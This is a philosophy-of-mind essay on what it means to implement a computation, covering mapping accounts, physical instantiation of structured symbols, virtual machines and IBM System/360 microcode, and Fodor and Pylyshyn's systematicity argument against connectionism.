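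In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla instead holds that a physical system implements a model if and only if the model, as people actually use it, accurately describes the system. In his example, an architect orders a lift that follows a simple table of states such as "door open, first floor". The engineer delivers a box that never moves. Pressing "up" changes a red light, which goes on and off in exactly the pattern the table prescribes for the floors. The box has the right causal pattern, but the architect's model is about being on one floor or another, so neither the box nor a wall implements it.

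Rescorla's answer works well for lifts and robots but less well for components like logic gates, because a gate's state is plausibly nothing more than how it interacts with other gates and with the inputs and outputs. For such cases, Rescorla borrows the requirements about counterfactuals, separate parts and natural groupings of states that Chalmers and others had proposed. He says that neither he nor anyone else has resolved every possible triviality worry.

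The problem with the wall seems to be the grouping "w1 or w4". Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, a summary of their 2024 book, propose a condition that excludes such groupings. A physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to. Knowing that the automaton is in A doesn't tell you whether it is at the start or has returned to A, but knowing that the wall is in w4 does, so the wall's states carry too much information. In a working gate, by contrast, knowing whether a 1 is 4.96 or 4.99 volts tells you nothing more about what comes next.

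A system bears what Anderson and Piccinini call the physical signature of the computation if it meets this condition and its states and transitions map in the right way. They argue that the condition rules out both the view that everything computes everything and the milder view, which Chalmers accepts, that everything computes something. Kersten (2026), reviewing their book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, lists usability by an agent among the conditions for computing. But in their reply to Miłkowski's commentary *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, Anderson and Piccinini say that a system nobody could use may still implement a computation. This matters for brains, which have no outside user.

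Some restriction on groupings seems necessary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a recent result by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal conditions, every artificial neural network implements every algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. This holds even on a definition that requires the network to respond correctly to interventions. Adding causes and counterfactuals to Putnam's original mapping is therefore not enough.

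### From "(A and B) and C" to physical states

Classicists need a mapping that matches states and also carries the structure of an expression over to the physical state that encodes it. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the physical instantiation mapping. It is the mapping F, with its physical relation R, from the definition of classicism. A row of memory cells, each holding two binary digits, illustrates what the mapping requires.

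The first step is to give each simple symbol a physical state. Let F(A) be a cell holding 01, F(B) a cell holding 10, and F(C) a cell holding 11.

Fodor and Pylyshyn warn that a code for each symbol is not enough. For example, if R simply puts the cells for one expression before the cells for the other, then "(A and B) and C" and "A and (B and C)" both become 01 10 11. The brackets leave no physical trace, so no process could respond to them.

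A better choice uses the spare code, 00, as a marker. Let R(x, y) be a cell holding 00, followed by the cells of x, followed by the cells of y. The expression is now built up in two stages:

1. F(A and B) = 00 01 10.
2. F((A and B) and C) = 00, then 00 01 10, then 11, which makes 00 00 01 10 11.

For comparison, "A and (B and C)" is encoded as 00 01 00 10 11, which has the same symbols and the same number of markers in a different physical order.

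A machine can now apply the rule that derives P from "P and Q" without using the meaning of any symbol. It skips the first marker and copies cells until it has copied one complete expression. To find the end, it keeps a count that starts at 1, goes up by 1 at each marker and down by 1 at each letter, and it stops at 0. For 00 00 01 10 11, the count after the first marker goes 2, 1, 0, and the machine has copied 00 01 10, which is "A and B". If it runs again on the result, it copies 01, which is A. Given "A and (B and C)", it copies A on the first run.

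The relation need not be the same physical property everywhere. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow a set of functionally equivalent properties, so one region of a brain might use order in space and another order in time, as long as the processes there treat the two alike.

R must also cause the machine's behaviour, as the definition of classicism requires. Imagine a second machine with the same row of cells, in which a timer connected to something else determines the output. An observer could still read "(A and B) and C" off the cells, but the machine would not be classical. One could tell the two machines apart by swapping the contents of the second and third cells, which turns the expression into "A and (B and C)". The first machine's output would change from "A and B" to A, while the second's would stay the same.

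Fodor and Pylyshyn mean their conditions to be literally true of the brain, so classicism is a claim about the physical substrate as well as about symbols.

### Many materials, but not any arrangement

Classicists often point out, correctly, that different materials can realise the same architecture. The relay and transistor gates are an example. Piccinini argues that it does not follow that any physical material, however arranged, makes up an architecture that can run digital algorithms.

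The gates show that this second claim is false. If we wire the contacts of the two relays in parallel instead of in series, with current still counting as 1, the pair computes OR. The transistor gate changes in the same way if we put the n-types in parallel and the p-types in series. Other arrangements of the same six transistors do nothing useful. The material is identical each time, and only its organisation determines which gate it is, or whether it is a gate.

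Even a weaker claim, that any material could realise any architecture if suitably arranged, goes too far. The material must have enough states that the rest of the system can respond to differently, and enough ways for one part to act on another. A substance that could not hold a state for more than a moment would make a poor memory. Arrangement would be irrelevant only if Putnam and Searle were right, because a suitable mapping would then make any object count as realising any architecture.

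The claim that classical cognition "could be realised in neurons" may mean that some possible arrangement of neurons would realise it or that the arrangement in our heads does. Networks of idealised neurons can form logic gates, but finding out whether the neurons in a brain do so requires studying brains.

### Constraints in both directions

The levels of a computing system constrain one another. Evidence that someone uses a certain algorithm is indirect evidence that they have an architecture that can run it, and so that some physical material is organised to realise that architecture.

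The material also limits which architectures a system can have. Piccinini argues that a system cannot have the processor and memory of an ordinary computer without components that work as logic gates, and cannot be a general-purpose analog computer without components that work as integrators. A system that lacks an architecture also cannot run the algorithms that depend on it.

Chirimuuta's case against digital signalling in brains starts from energy. Computers keep their 0s and 1s distinct by preventing most physical properties of their parts from making any difference, which wastes energy. Natural selection strongly favours saving energy, so she expects evolution to have used whatever properties cells happened to have. If she is right, the brain may not clearly separate the properties that carry the code from those that do not, in which case it would lack the digits that Piccinini thinks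 classicism needs. Her argument gives a reason to expect this, but evolution might still have produced reliable digits where they benefit an animal enough, and only evidence about actual brains can settle whether it has.

Such evidence has to be about the right scale. Examining the six transistors one at a time would not reveal an AND gate. Similarly, showing that single neurons are not logic gates would not show that groups of them are not. A classicist can also reply that one architecture in the brain makes up another. These replies affect where to look and what would count as finding a classical architecture, but the search remains relevant.

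The classicist can therefore set aside facts about implementation that concern only which of several adequate materials a system uses. But classicism does depend on whether neurons, organised as they are, are adequate. If nothing in the brain corresponded to the relation R, or if something did but no other process responded to it, classicism would be false, however well its algorithms matched what people do.

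## Third sense: executing a virtual machine stored in digital memory

An AND gate computes AND because of how its transistors are connected, so an engineer who wants OR has to connect them differently. A stored-program computer can perform a new task without rewiring, because instructions in its memory determine what its circuits do next. Those instructions can even make it behave like a different computer, which is often what programmers mean when they say that one machine "implements" another.

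### Stored programs

Piccinini calls a digital system hardwired if someone has to change its physical connections to change its operations. Programmers of some early computers did this by plugging in cables for each new task. A plastic system changes its own organisation over time, as neural circuits do. In a program-controlled system, stored instructions select the operations and the circuits don't change.

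An ordinary computer is program-controlled. Its memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding a short string of digits. A cell's number is called its address. The processor, which does the arithmetic, has a few small stores of its own called registers. One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction.

The processor repeats a cycle of three steps. First, it fetches an instruction by copying the contents of the cell whose address is in the program counter, and it advances the counter to the next cell. Then it decodes the instruction. If the instruction is 5040, for example, the 5 might switch on the adding circuit and the 040 might connect that circuit to cell 40. Finally, it executes the instruction, here by adding the number in cell 40 to a number already in a register. Some instructions put a new address in the program counter, perhaps only if the last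 result was zero. These jumps let a program repeat a series of steps or choose between two different series.

A stored-program computer encodes instructions and numbers as the same kind of digit string. The string 5040 makes the processor add something when the program counter points to it, but a program can also copy the string or subtract 1 from it. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that programs can therefore serve as data, but that a classical machine need not use this ability. If a program never has to change or examine itself, an engineer can hardwire all of it.

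### Interpreters, compilers and guest systems

A virtual machine is a machine that software provides on top of another machine, the host. Programs written for the virtual machine are its guests. Programmers use "virtual machine" for several arrangements, which place different demands on the host.

An interpreter is a host program that reads a guest program one instruction at a time and does what each instruction requires. The guest program stays in memory as data throughout. A compiler instead translates the whole guest program into the host's own instructions beforehand, after which the original can be deleted. A computer can also run a complete guest operating system, such as Linux on a Windows laptop. The guest usually uses instructions that the host's processor already has, so most of them need no translation. Software called a virtual machine monitor handles only the few that could interfere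 with the rest of the computer.

Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg gave the standard definition for guest systems in 1974. They defined a virtual machine as an efficient, isolated duplicate of the real machine, and set three conditions for the monitor that provides it. Guest programs must behave as they would on the bare machine, except for differences in timing and available memory. The processor must execute all harmless instructions without help from the monitor. The monitor must control memory and other resources so that a guest cannot take more than its share.

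Popek and Goldberg also proved a theorem about which computers can support such a monitor. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a post by a university teacher of operating systems, explains it using two terms. A sensitive instruction reads or changes state that only the operating system should control. A privileged instruction traps if an ordinary program tries to use it, meaning the hardware stops the program and hands control to the supervising software. If all sensitive instructions are privileged, the monitor can run a whole guest system like an ordinary program and safely imitate each instruction that traps.

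The post presents this as a condition that any processor must meet, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. Popek and Goldberg give the PDP-10 as an example of a machine that fails the condition. It has an instruction for leaving supervisor mode that does not trap, so a guest could use that instruction without the monitor gaining control.

An interpreter does not provide a virtual machine under the 1974 definition, because no guest instruction runs directly on the processor. Programmers still call interpreters virtual machines, and interpreters are the more useful comparison for cognitive science. Classicists want a symbol-processing machine to run on neurons, which are organised very differently, so an efficient duplicate of the host would not help them.

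### Thirteen times twelve on a stack machine

A stack machine keeps its numbers in a pile and works on those at the top. PUSH 13 puts 13 on the pile. MULTIPLY takes the top two numbers off and puts their product back. The program PUSH 13, PUSH 12, MULTIPLY leaves 156 on the pile.

Suppose a host computer has no stack and runs this program through an interpreter. We can let 1 stand for PUSH, 2 for MULTIPLY and 0 for "stop". Before the program starts, the host's memory looks like this:

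| Address | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | host instructions | the interpreter |
| 100 and 101 | 1 and 13 | PUSH 13 |
| 102 and 103 | 1 and 12 | PUSH 12 |
| 104 | 2 | MULTIPLY |
| 105 | 0 | stop |
| 200 | 100 | the stack machine's program counter |
| 201 | 300 | the stack pointer: the address of the next free cell in the stack |
| 300 onwards | empty | the stack |

The next table shows what the host does for each instruction of the stack machine, reading down each column in turn.

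| Host step | PUSH 13 | PUSH 12 | MULTIPLY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the program counter in cell 200 | 100 | 102 | 104 |
| Read the cell with that address | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jump to the part of the interpreter for that code | PUSH | PUSH | MULTIPLY |
| Read the number in the following cell | 13 | 12 | none |
| Read the stack pointer in cell 201 | 300 | 301 | 302 |
| Read the top two numbers in the stack | none | none | 12, then 13 |
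| Multiply them | none | none | 156 |
| Write a number to the stack | 13 to cell 300 | 12 to cell 301 | 156 to cell 300 |
| Write the new stack pointer to cell 201 | 301 | 302 | 301 |
| Write the new program counter to cell 200 | 102 | 104 | 105 |

On its next pass, the interpreter reads 0 in cell 105 and stops. The three instructions have taken 26 host steps, counting the two stack reads separately. Each step needs at least one host instruction, which the processor fetches from the interpreter's cells using its own program counter. Two program counters are therefore in use at once. The processor's counter repeatedly goes through the interpreter's loop, while the one in cell 200 moves from 100 to 105.

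The number 12 is still in cell 301 at the end. It is no longer on the stack, but only because the stack pointer marks cell 301 as free, so the next PUSH will overwrite it. Nothing physically distinguishes a cell in the stack from any other cell. The stack exists because of how the interpreter consistently uses those addresses.

If the host can add but not multiply, the programmer can replace the multiplication step with eleven additions. The program in cells 100 to 105 stays the same, and MULTIPLY is still a single operation of the stack machine.

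### What the host needs

To run the interpreter, the host needs memory cells that hold digits, because a state halfway between 1 and 2 in cell 104 would not select any part of the interpreter. This memory must be separate from the processor and keep its contents until something overwrites them. The host must also be able to use a stored number as an address, as it does when it finds 100 in cell 200 and then reads cell 100. Finally, it needs conditional jumps so that the code in a cell can determine what happens next.

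Piccinini similarly defines a virtual machine as an arrangement of instructions and data in a digital computer's memory, together with the execution of those instructions on the data. To implement one, he says, a system must encode it digitally, hold it in memory locations distinct from the processors, have digital addresses, and keep track of which locations to use at each step. He adds that it needs "much more", which would include conditional jumps. Together, these requirements describe a program-controlled digital computer.

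Piccinini notes that the virtual machine may be stored in virtual memory. Virtual memory gives each program its own set of addresses, which the hardware and operating system translate into physical ones. Cell 300 in the example might be physical cell 81,300, or its contents might be on a disk until the host needs them.

### Forgetful machines and parallel machines

Fodor and Pylyshyn use the term "virtual machine" in two places in their 1988 paper, and the two uses have different requirements. One is in a footnote about the VAX, a computer common at the time. They write there that the VAX can simulate, i.e. implement, a virtual machine with a parallel architecture, and that the algorithm would then be parallel.

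For example, the VAX might have to simulate a parallel machine whose two units hold 0 and 1 and swap values at each tick. After one tick, the units should hold 1 and 0. A serial computer that updates the first unit and then the second gets 1 and 1, because it overwrites the 0 before the second unit can copy it. To get the right answer, it has to store both new values in spare cells before replacing the old ones. It can do this because it has addressed memory and a program that keeps the old and new values apart. The VAX footnote therefore relies on the third sense of "implementation", execution of a stored machine.

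In the other passage, Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss students who doubt that computers can model the mind because computers don't forget or get bored. They say that teachers respond by introducing these students to virtual machines and showing them that some do forget, get bored and make mistakes. A virtual machine could forget if its program gave each stored item a strength, reduced every strength a little on each cycle, and deleted any item whose strength reached zero. It would forget even though the memory chips kept their contents perfectly.

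A classroom demonstration of this would also involve a stored program on a digital computer. But Fodor and Pylyshyn use it to support their claim that only the algorithm and its representations belong to the psychological hypothesis, which requires only the first sense of "implementation". If people forget because items in memory lose strength, the psychologist's hypothesis can be true whether a stored program reduces the strengths or the connections between neurons weaken. The lesson does not imply that a mind is a virtual machine in digital memory.

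### The same computer with and without a microprogram

IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether one machine is executing another. All the models were meant to run the same programs, though the fastest was over 1,000 times as powerful as the slowest. IBM's engineers used "architecture" for the system as a programmer sees it, and distinguished this from the flow of data inside the machine, the logic design and the physical implementation. Their sense of "architecture" is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's user's manual, and further from Piccinini's organised components, which differed greatly between models.

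Many of the models were microprogrammed, meaning that the processor carried out each of the programmer's instructions by running a short series of simpler microinstructions from a special memory. Shirriff (2022), in *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode*, describes part of an addition on the Model 50. After earlier microinstructions have fetched and decoded the add instruction and put the two numbers in internal registers, the microinstruction at micro-address 0220 adds them and stores the sum. In the same step, it records whether the sum is positive, negative or zero, and switches to a separate series of microinstructions if the sum is too large.

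The 16 general registers that a programmer of the Model 50 uses are really cells in a small, fast memory inside the processor, much as the stack machine's program counter was cell 200. On the slower Model 30, according to Weber's *Microprogramming the IBM System/360 Model 30*, each microprogram word has 60 bits, and the machine takes 750 billionths of a second to fetch and execute one. Both models store digital instructions, find them by address and keep track of their place, so they execute the System/360 machine in the third sense.

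Other models had no microprogram. *The IBM System/360*, a collection of papers and commentary on the family, lists the Models 44, 75 and 91 as hard-wired, and Shirriff agrees. The Model 75 is the best one to compare with the Model 50, because the 44 and 91 left out some instructions. In a 1964 paper in the collection, W. Y. Stevens discussed the fastest model then planned, which IBM later replaced with the Model 75. He explained that it had too many independent operations going on at once for a single microprogram to control easily. IBM also had no read-only memory fast enough for it, so the engineers built its control from ordinary logic circuits.

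Both the Model 50 and the Model 75 are stored-program computers that run a programmer's code from memory. The Model 50 executes System/360 instructions by running a stored microprogram, while the Model 75 has circuits that execute them directly. The circuits of the Model 75 therefore realise the System/360 architecture in the second sense of "implementation", with no stored machine in between. A programmer who saw only a program's results could not tell which model had run it.

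One way to tell a stored machine from a wired one is to ask how someone would change it. IBM could correct a design error in the Model 50 by supplying a new microprogram, whereas the Model 75 would need different circuits. But the Model 50's microprogram was a pattern etched in sheets of copper, and replacing a sheet is not very different from rewiring. The Model 25 is a clearer example of a stored machine, because it kept its microprogram in the same rewritable memory as its users' programs. According to *The IBM System/360*, the microprogram took up 16 of the largest version's 48 kilobytes, and interpreting the System/360 instructions slowed the machine by a factor of about 45.

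A machine that executes another can itself be running on a further machine. Shirriff's simulator of the Model 50 runs in a web browser, so a System/360 program can run on microcode, which runs on the simulator, which runs on the browser, which runs on a laptop's processor. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that "implements" is transitive and "goes all the way down". The program does run on transistors, but the transistors realise the laptop's processor, whereas the processor executes the browser's instructions. The sequence has to end with something other than a stored program, because a stored program does nothing unless something executes it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this when they say that some functions of a classical computer must be wired in.

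### Compiled code

A compiler might turn PUSH 13, PUSH 12, MULTIPLY into three host instructions that put 13 in one register, put 12 in another and multiply them. Since both numbers are fixed in advance, a good compiler may do the multiplication itself and produce a single instruction that puts 156 in a register. In either case, the finished program has no stack, stack pointer or second program counter, and it doesn't use the codes 1 and 2.

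The host computes the same result under the control of a stored program, but it does not execute a stack machine. Compiling relates two descriptions, as Wiggershaus observed, and only the compiled one is in the computer when the program runs. If the compiled program has three instructions, the host still multiplies the two numbers, but if it has only one, the host doesn't even run the original algorithm.

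Some compiled programs keep more of the virtual machine. A conservative compiler might leave the stack in cells 300 and 301 and update the stack pointer after each instruction, even though nothing reads the virtual machine's codes from memory any more. The stack machine probably doesn't disappear at any exact point. To assess a claim about the brain, we need to know which parts of the virtual machine the claim requires. If a classicist says that people hold intermediate results in a stack, a program that never uses a stack would not support the claim, whatever language it was written in.

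### A universal machine and a target without rules

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. The machine it imitates, the target, need not store any rules. Suppose the target only adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s. It moves right over each 1, writes a 1 on the first blank square, and stops. Someone could build it from gears without writing its rules down anywhere inside it.

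To imitate the target, the universal machine needs a tape that encodes the two rules and the row of 1s, and marks the target's position and state. For each step of the target, it goes to the marked position, reads the symbol there and searches the rules for the one that applies. It then returns to that position and makes the change. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the universal machine can represent the target's rules explicitly even though the target itself does not.

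This is still execution in the third sense, because the rules are in the host's memory. Only the host has to store a description, so examining the target alone would not reveal one. A theory that thinking follows no explicit rules could be true of a mind that a brain executes from explicit rules, or of a mind with no stored rules anywhere.

The universal machine does not fit Piccinini's list perfectly. It encodes its target digitally, keeps the description on a tape separate from its control unit, and keeps track of where it is. But the squares on its tape have no numbers, so it finds things by moving along the tape until it reaches a mark. Either the universal machine does not implement virtual machines in Piccinini's sense, or "addresses" should cover any reliable way of finding a stored item. The broader reading seems better, because it would be odd to exclude the machine that first showed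 how one computer can execute the description of another. On that reading, a brain without numbered memory locations could still qualify, but it would need some way to find the right item at each step.

### How much independence execution gives

A virtual machine can differ from its host in many ways. It can multiply on a host that only adds, and it can be parallel on a serial host. IBM relied on this to keep its existing customers. Microprograms on various System/360 models also executed the instructions of older IBM computers, including the 1401, which worked on variable-length strings of characters, and the 7070, which worked in decimal. *The IBM System/360* reports that a Model 65 executing the instructions of the older 7090 was faster than a real 7090.

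The guest still depends on the host for its speed and for enough memory to hold the guest's state and the interpreter. Above all, the host must be a digital, program-controlled computer. The mechanical adding machine could not execute PUSH 13, however large its wheels, because it has nowhere to store the instruction and no way to decode it. An analog computer made only of integrators could not execute it either, even with much greater accuracy.

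A classicist who says that the brain executes a virtual machine in this sense can therefore ignore which arithmetic operations neurons perform, but must assume that neurons make up a digital memory, a way of finding items in it and a control system that follows stored instructions. Piccinini's strong version of the Classical language of thought has the same requirements, which is why he thinks an appeal to such a virtual machine begs the question. Some people who call the mind a virtual machine mean something looser. Someone who holds only the moderate version, which does without stored programs, cannot appeal to the third sense without adopting the strong version.

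## The argument that neural networks merely implement classical cognition

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind is classical without examining any brains. They began with a pattern in what people are able to think, and used the word "implementation" to explain why neither network models nor most facts about neurons could upset their conclusion. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Thought is systematic. For example, whoever can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
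2. Only structured symbols, together with operations that are sensitive to their structure, explain this.
3. A network model of thought either has such symbols and operations or lacks them.
4. If it lacks them, it fails as a theory of thought.
5. If it has them, it implements a classical system.
6. How something implements a classical system is irrelevant to psychology.
7. So a network model of thought either fails or is irrelevant to psychology.

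The steps leave out two other options that they gave connectionists. One was to accept structured symbols but hold that one thought leads to another by association, which they rejected because association takes no account of structure. The other, which they were happy to allow, was to model only some mental processes, such as drawing statistical inferences. Step 7 is therefore about networks as a general theory of thinking.

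### Why thought seems to need structure

Someone who learns English from a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this in their grammar, though they do have them in their vocabulary. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that thinking has no such gaps either, in people or in other animals. They were "prepared to bet" that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the reverse.

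Inference seems to be systematic too. Anyone who concludes that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went" will also conclude it from "John, Mary and Susan went".

Classicists had relied on productivity, the claim that people can in principle think an unlimited number of thoughts. Connectionists could reject that claim because brains are finite. Systematicity is harder to reject, since it concerns only short, everyday thoughts.

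If the thought that John loves Mary consists of symbols for John, loving and Mary in a certain arrangement, a system that can build it has everything it needs to build the thought that Mary loves John. In a network with one node for each thought, the node for "John loves Mary" can exist without a node for "Mary loves John". A connectionist could include both, but would still have to explain why every brain has both. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that classical architecture was the only known mechanism that could produce this pattern.

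They also considered networks that represent a thought as a set of active features, such as "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". This works until a person has two thoughts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A connectionist could add more specific features, such as "John as lover of Mary", but would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

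Step 2 is less secure than it sounds, because a classical system can also be unsystematic. Suppose its grammar has one class of names that can come before a verb and another that can come after it, with John only in the first and Mary only in the second. The system has structured symbols and operations that respond to the structure, but it can represent John loving Mary without being able to represent Mary loving John. To get systematicity, the classicist has to add that a name can go in either position.

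The classicist still has an advantage, because this one addition covers every name and verb. With 100 names and 10 verbs there are 99,000 thoughts about one person doing something to another, which form 49,500 pairs like the one about John and Mary. A network with a separate node for each thought needs a separate assumption for each pair.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, defends this part of the argument against two objections. One is that systematicity is true by definition, which some philosophers believe because we would not credit someone with the thought that John loves Mary unless they could also think that Mary loves John. Lormand replies that if each thought is a single node, it is a mystery why people have so many thoughts and never mere "pseudothoughts", states that are like thoughts but lack such connections to other thoughts.

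The other objection is that evolution could have produced systematic minds directly. Lormand accepts this for an imaginary insect whose only thoughts are that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near, since it might be born with a node for each thought. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, so these thoughts cannot all be innate. If evolution made human thought systematic, it probably did so by giving people an architecture that makes their thought systematic.

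### Facts that classicists assign to implementation

Connectionists had other reasons for preferring networks, many based on facts about brains. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that several of these facts concern only how the brain implements cognition.

| Fact | What connectionists inferred | The classicist's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, but people recognise words in under a second | The brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row, far fewer than a typical program uses | Absolute speed depends on implementation, and classical systems can also work in parallel |
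| Brain damage usually reduces performance gradually | The brain spreads each memory over many units | A classical memory register can also spread its contents over physical space |
| Neural activity is noisy and behaviour varies | Thinking does not follow rigid rules | Fixed rules can give variable results when they interact with noisy material |
| After imagining the letter A repeatedly, people find A harder to imagine, but not B | Symbols in the head are active, unlike those in a computer's memory | The material that encodes a symbol may change with use |

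They suggested testing whether a claim is about implementation by asking whether it is also true of the hardware of an ordinary computer, such as the VAX. Most programs on a VAX are serial, but nearly the whole machine is electrically active at once, and each access to memory sends pulses through a large part of it. So VAX hardware is "massively parallel" too. It is also a network in which elements change state when enough excitation reaches them, yet the VAX processes symbols as a von Neumann machine. The fact that a brain is such a network therefore does not show that thinking consists of spreading activation.

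The VAX test is good for catching this mistake, but it can't show that the brain's parts, like a VAX's, are organised into processors and memory. We know that a VAX is organised this way because engineers designed it that way. The test also doesn't show that facts about hardware are useless as evidence. The time a VAX takes for one addition is a fact about its implementation, but someone who knew it could rule out some of the algorithms a program might be running.

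The classicists' treatment of speed allows for this. They accepted relative speed as evidence about algorithms, much as Pylyshyn had used it to study mental rotation. They said absolute speed has no bearing unless we have at least a partial theory of how neurons implement the basic operations, so its irrelevance came from what scientists did not know in 1988. Similarly, they said that very little about cognitive architecture follows from the known facts about neurons, but added that this was not an a priori claim.

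### Where the meaning shifts

The word "implements" first appears in step 5, and the argument works only if it has the same meaning in step 6. Whether each step is true depends on which of the three senses is used.

| Sense | Step 5: a network with structured symbols implements a classical system | Step 6: implementation is irrelevant to psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Running an algorithm | True if the network carries out classical operations on those symbols | True of differences between machines that can all run the algorithm |
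| Realising an architecture | True only if the network's parts make up components that store and process symbols | False, because without suitable components nothing can run the algorithm |
| Executing a stored virtual machine | True only if the network works as a program-controlled digital computer | False, because the brain would have to be such a computer |

Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples for step 5 include a network that implements a Turing machine and memory registers made of connectionist networks. In these examples, networks make up the parts of a classical machine, so they fit the second sense best. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, instead reads their "implementation" as a technical term from computer science, as when assembly language implements a Pascal program and machine code implements the assembly language. Pascal then defines a virtual machine, which suggests a meaning closer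 to the third sense.

They support step 6 with the lesson for students who doubt that computers can model minds, which is that only the algorithm and its representations belong to the psychological hypothesis. This lesson needs only the first sense of "implementation", running an algorithm. So step 5 says that a network might constitute a classical machine, while the argument for step 6 is about running the same algorithm on different machines.

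The lesson is also about the computer running the simulation rather than the brain being studied. A psychologist who simulates a child's subtraction on a VAX makes no claim about the VAX and could have used another computer. The hypothesis is about the child, and it implies that something in the child's brain holds the symbols and performs the steps. Facts about the brain can therefore count against the hypothesis, unlike facts about the VAX.

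"Irrelevant" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a theory of thinking need not mention a fact, or that the fact is not evidence for or against the theory. For example, a theory of mental arithmetic need not mention milliseconds, but psychologists test such theories by measuring response times in milliseconds. The classicist's lesson supports irrelevance only in the first sense, but step 7 protects classicism from neuroscience only if "irrelevant" has the second.

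### The missing level

Piccinini thinks the argument goes wrong because it treats all evidence as being either about algorithms and representations, which classicists leave to psychology, or about implementation. Everything neuroscience discovers is then classed as implementation, and so as irrelevant. Adding architecture as a level between the two makes this classification untenable. For example, whether the brain has a memory separate from its processors is a question about architecture. The answer helps determine which algorithms the brain can run, but it is not about a particular algorithm or only about what neurons are made of.

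As Piccinini points out, Fodor wrote in 1998 that notions like computational state and representation are presumably not available in the language of neurology. If Fodor were right, neuroscientists could describe the material but never find a representation in it, and the two-way classification would make sense. Piccinini replies that neuroscientists routinely study neural representations. Marr's 1976 list of levels also included adders and memories, so other classifications were available.

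A classicist can accept the extra level and still resist the conclusion. If steps 1 and 2 are true, the brain must have some architecture that can process structured symbols, and all that is left for neuroscientists to discover is which one. Gregor Mendel inferred that pea plants pass on discrete hereditary factors long before anyone knew what a gene was made of. The classicist similarly infers hidden structure from behaviour.

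Piccinini accepts that if the Classical language of thought exists, the brain has an architecture to support it. Classicists infer from the evidence for classical thought that the brain has this architecture, while Piccinini argues that the brain lacks it and so the theory is false. Who is right depends partly on what neuroscientists find and partly on how strong the evidence is that only a classical system could be systematic.

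### Arguing from a rival's failure

Piccinini groups the systematicity argument with others of the same form: classicism can explain some ability, a certain nonclassical system can't, so classicism is probably the explanation. He objects that a different nonclassical system might explain the ability.

One of his examples is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of network, with input units connected directly to an output unit, cannot compute it. The proof does not apply to networks in general, because a network with a middle layer can compute it. One middle unit responds if at least one input is 1, another responds only if both are, and the output unit responds if the first middle unit is active and the second is not.

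Piccinini also argues from the finite size of brains. Without outside help such as pencil and paper, a brain can do no more than some very large finite automaton. Engineers could build devices with that much computational power in many ways, some digital and some not, and behaviour alone would not tell us which a brain resembles.

Classicists may reply that they are interested in competence, which is what a mind could do with unlimited memory and time. They may say that human competence is that of a universal Turing machine, which reads digital symbols and instructions. Piccinini answers that a universal machine must have unlimited memory, store data and instructions, and follow those instructions, but that none of this requires digits or a memory separate from the processors. People can follow any spoken instructions they can remember, perhaps without storing them digitally.

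This is a good answer to an argument about computing power, but it does not explain systematicity. Two finite automata can have similar power even though only one has gaps in its abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why human abilities lack such gaps. The mere possibility of other architectures does not explain this. Someone would have to describe one and show that it explains why the gaps are absent.

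The classicist's best answer to the charge of generalising from one rival is that step 3 divides all possible systems into two groups. Either a system has structured symbols and operations that respond to their structure, or it doesn't. The argument then rules out every system that doesn't, not just one kind of network, so only classical systems remain.

But this answer makes classicism a weaker theory. If this kind of structure is enough to make a system classical, a brain could be classical without digits, stored programs or separate processors and memory. If classicism also requires digits, as Piccinini thinks, the two groups do not cover everything, because a system might have structured representations that vary continuously. The classicist can have a complete division or a theory with strong implications for the architecture, but systematicity does not establish both. Piccinini also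 cites later networks that he thinks are systematic enough to count as rivals.

### The autonomy of psychology

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant. They thought the real dispute was whether psychology is autonomous, and distinguished two versions of the claim that it is.

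The claim that cognition is independent of its implementation has two versions. The first is that we can specify a cognitive theory without mentioning its implementation, just as we can understand a program in Prolog, a language based on logic, without knowing anything about the software and hardware beneath it. The second is that nothing about the implementation can affect cognitive processes. Chater and Oaksford call the second version absurd, and note that Pylyshyn himself said that implementation affects reliability and the consequences of damage. So even if the first version is true, implementation may still matter to cognition.

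They illustrate this with a slow way to add, which is to subtract 1 from the second number and add 1 to the first until the second number is 0. Adding 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 this way takes a million rounds, but most people can do the sum in under a second. At 100 rounds a second it would take nearly three hours, and even at 10,000 rounds a second it would take 100 seconds. People must therefore be using another method, and the speed of neurons is part of the evidence for this.

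Classicists replied to arguments about speed that firing may not be the relevant neural event, so the 100-step limit "excludes nothing". This does make the exact limit uncertain, but the slow method would be fast enough only if some process in the brain finished a round every microsecond, about a thousandth of the duration of a nerve impulse. So even a very rough theory of how neurons carry out steps is enough to exclude some algorithms.

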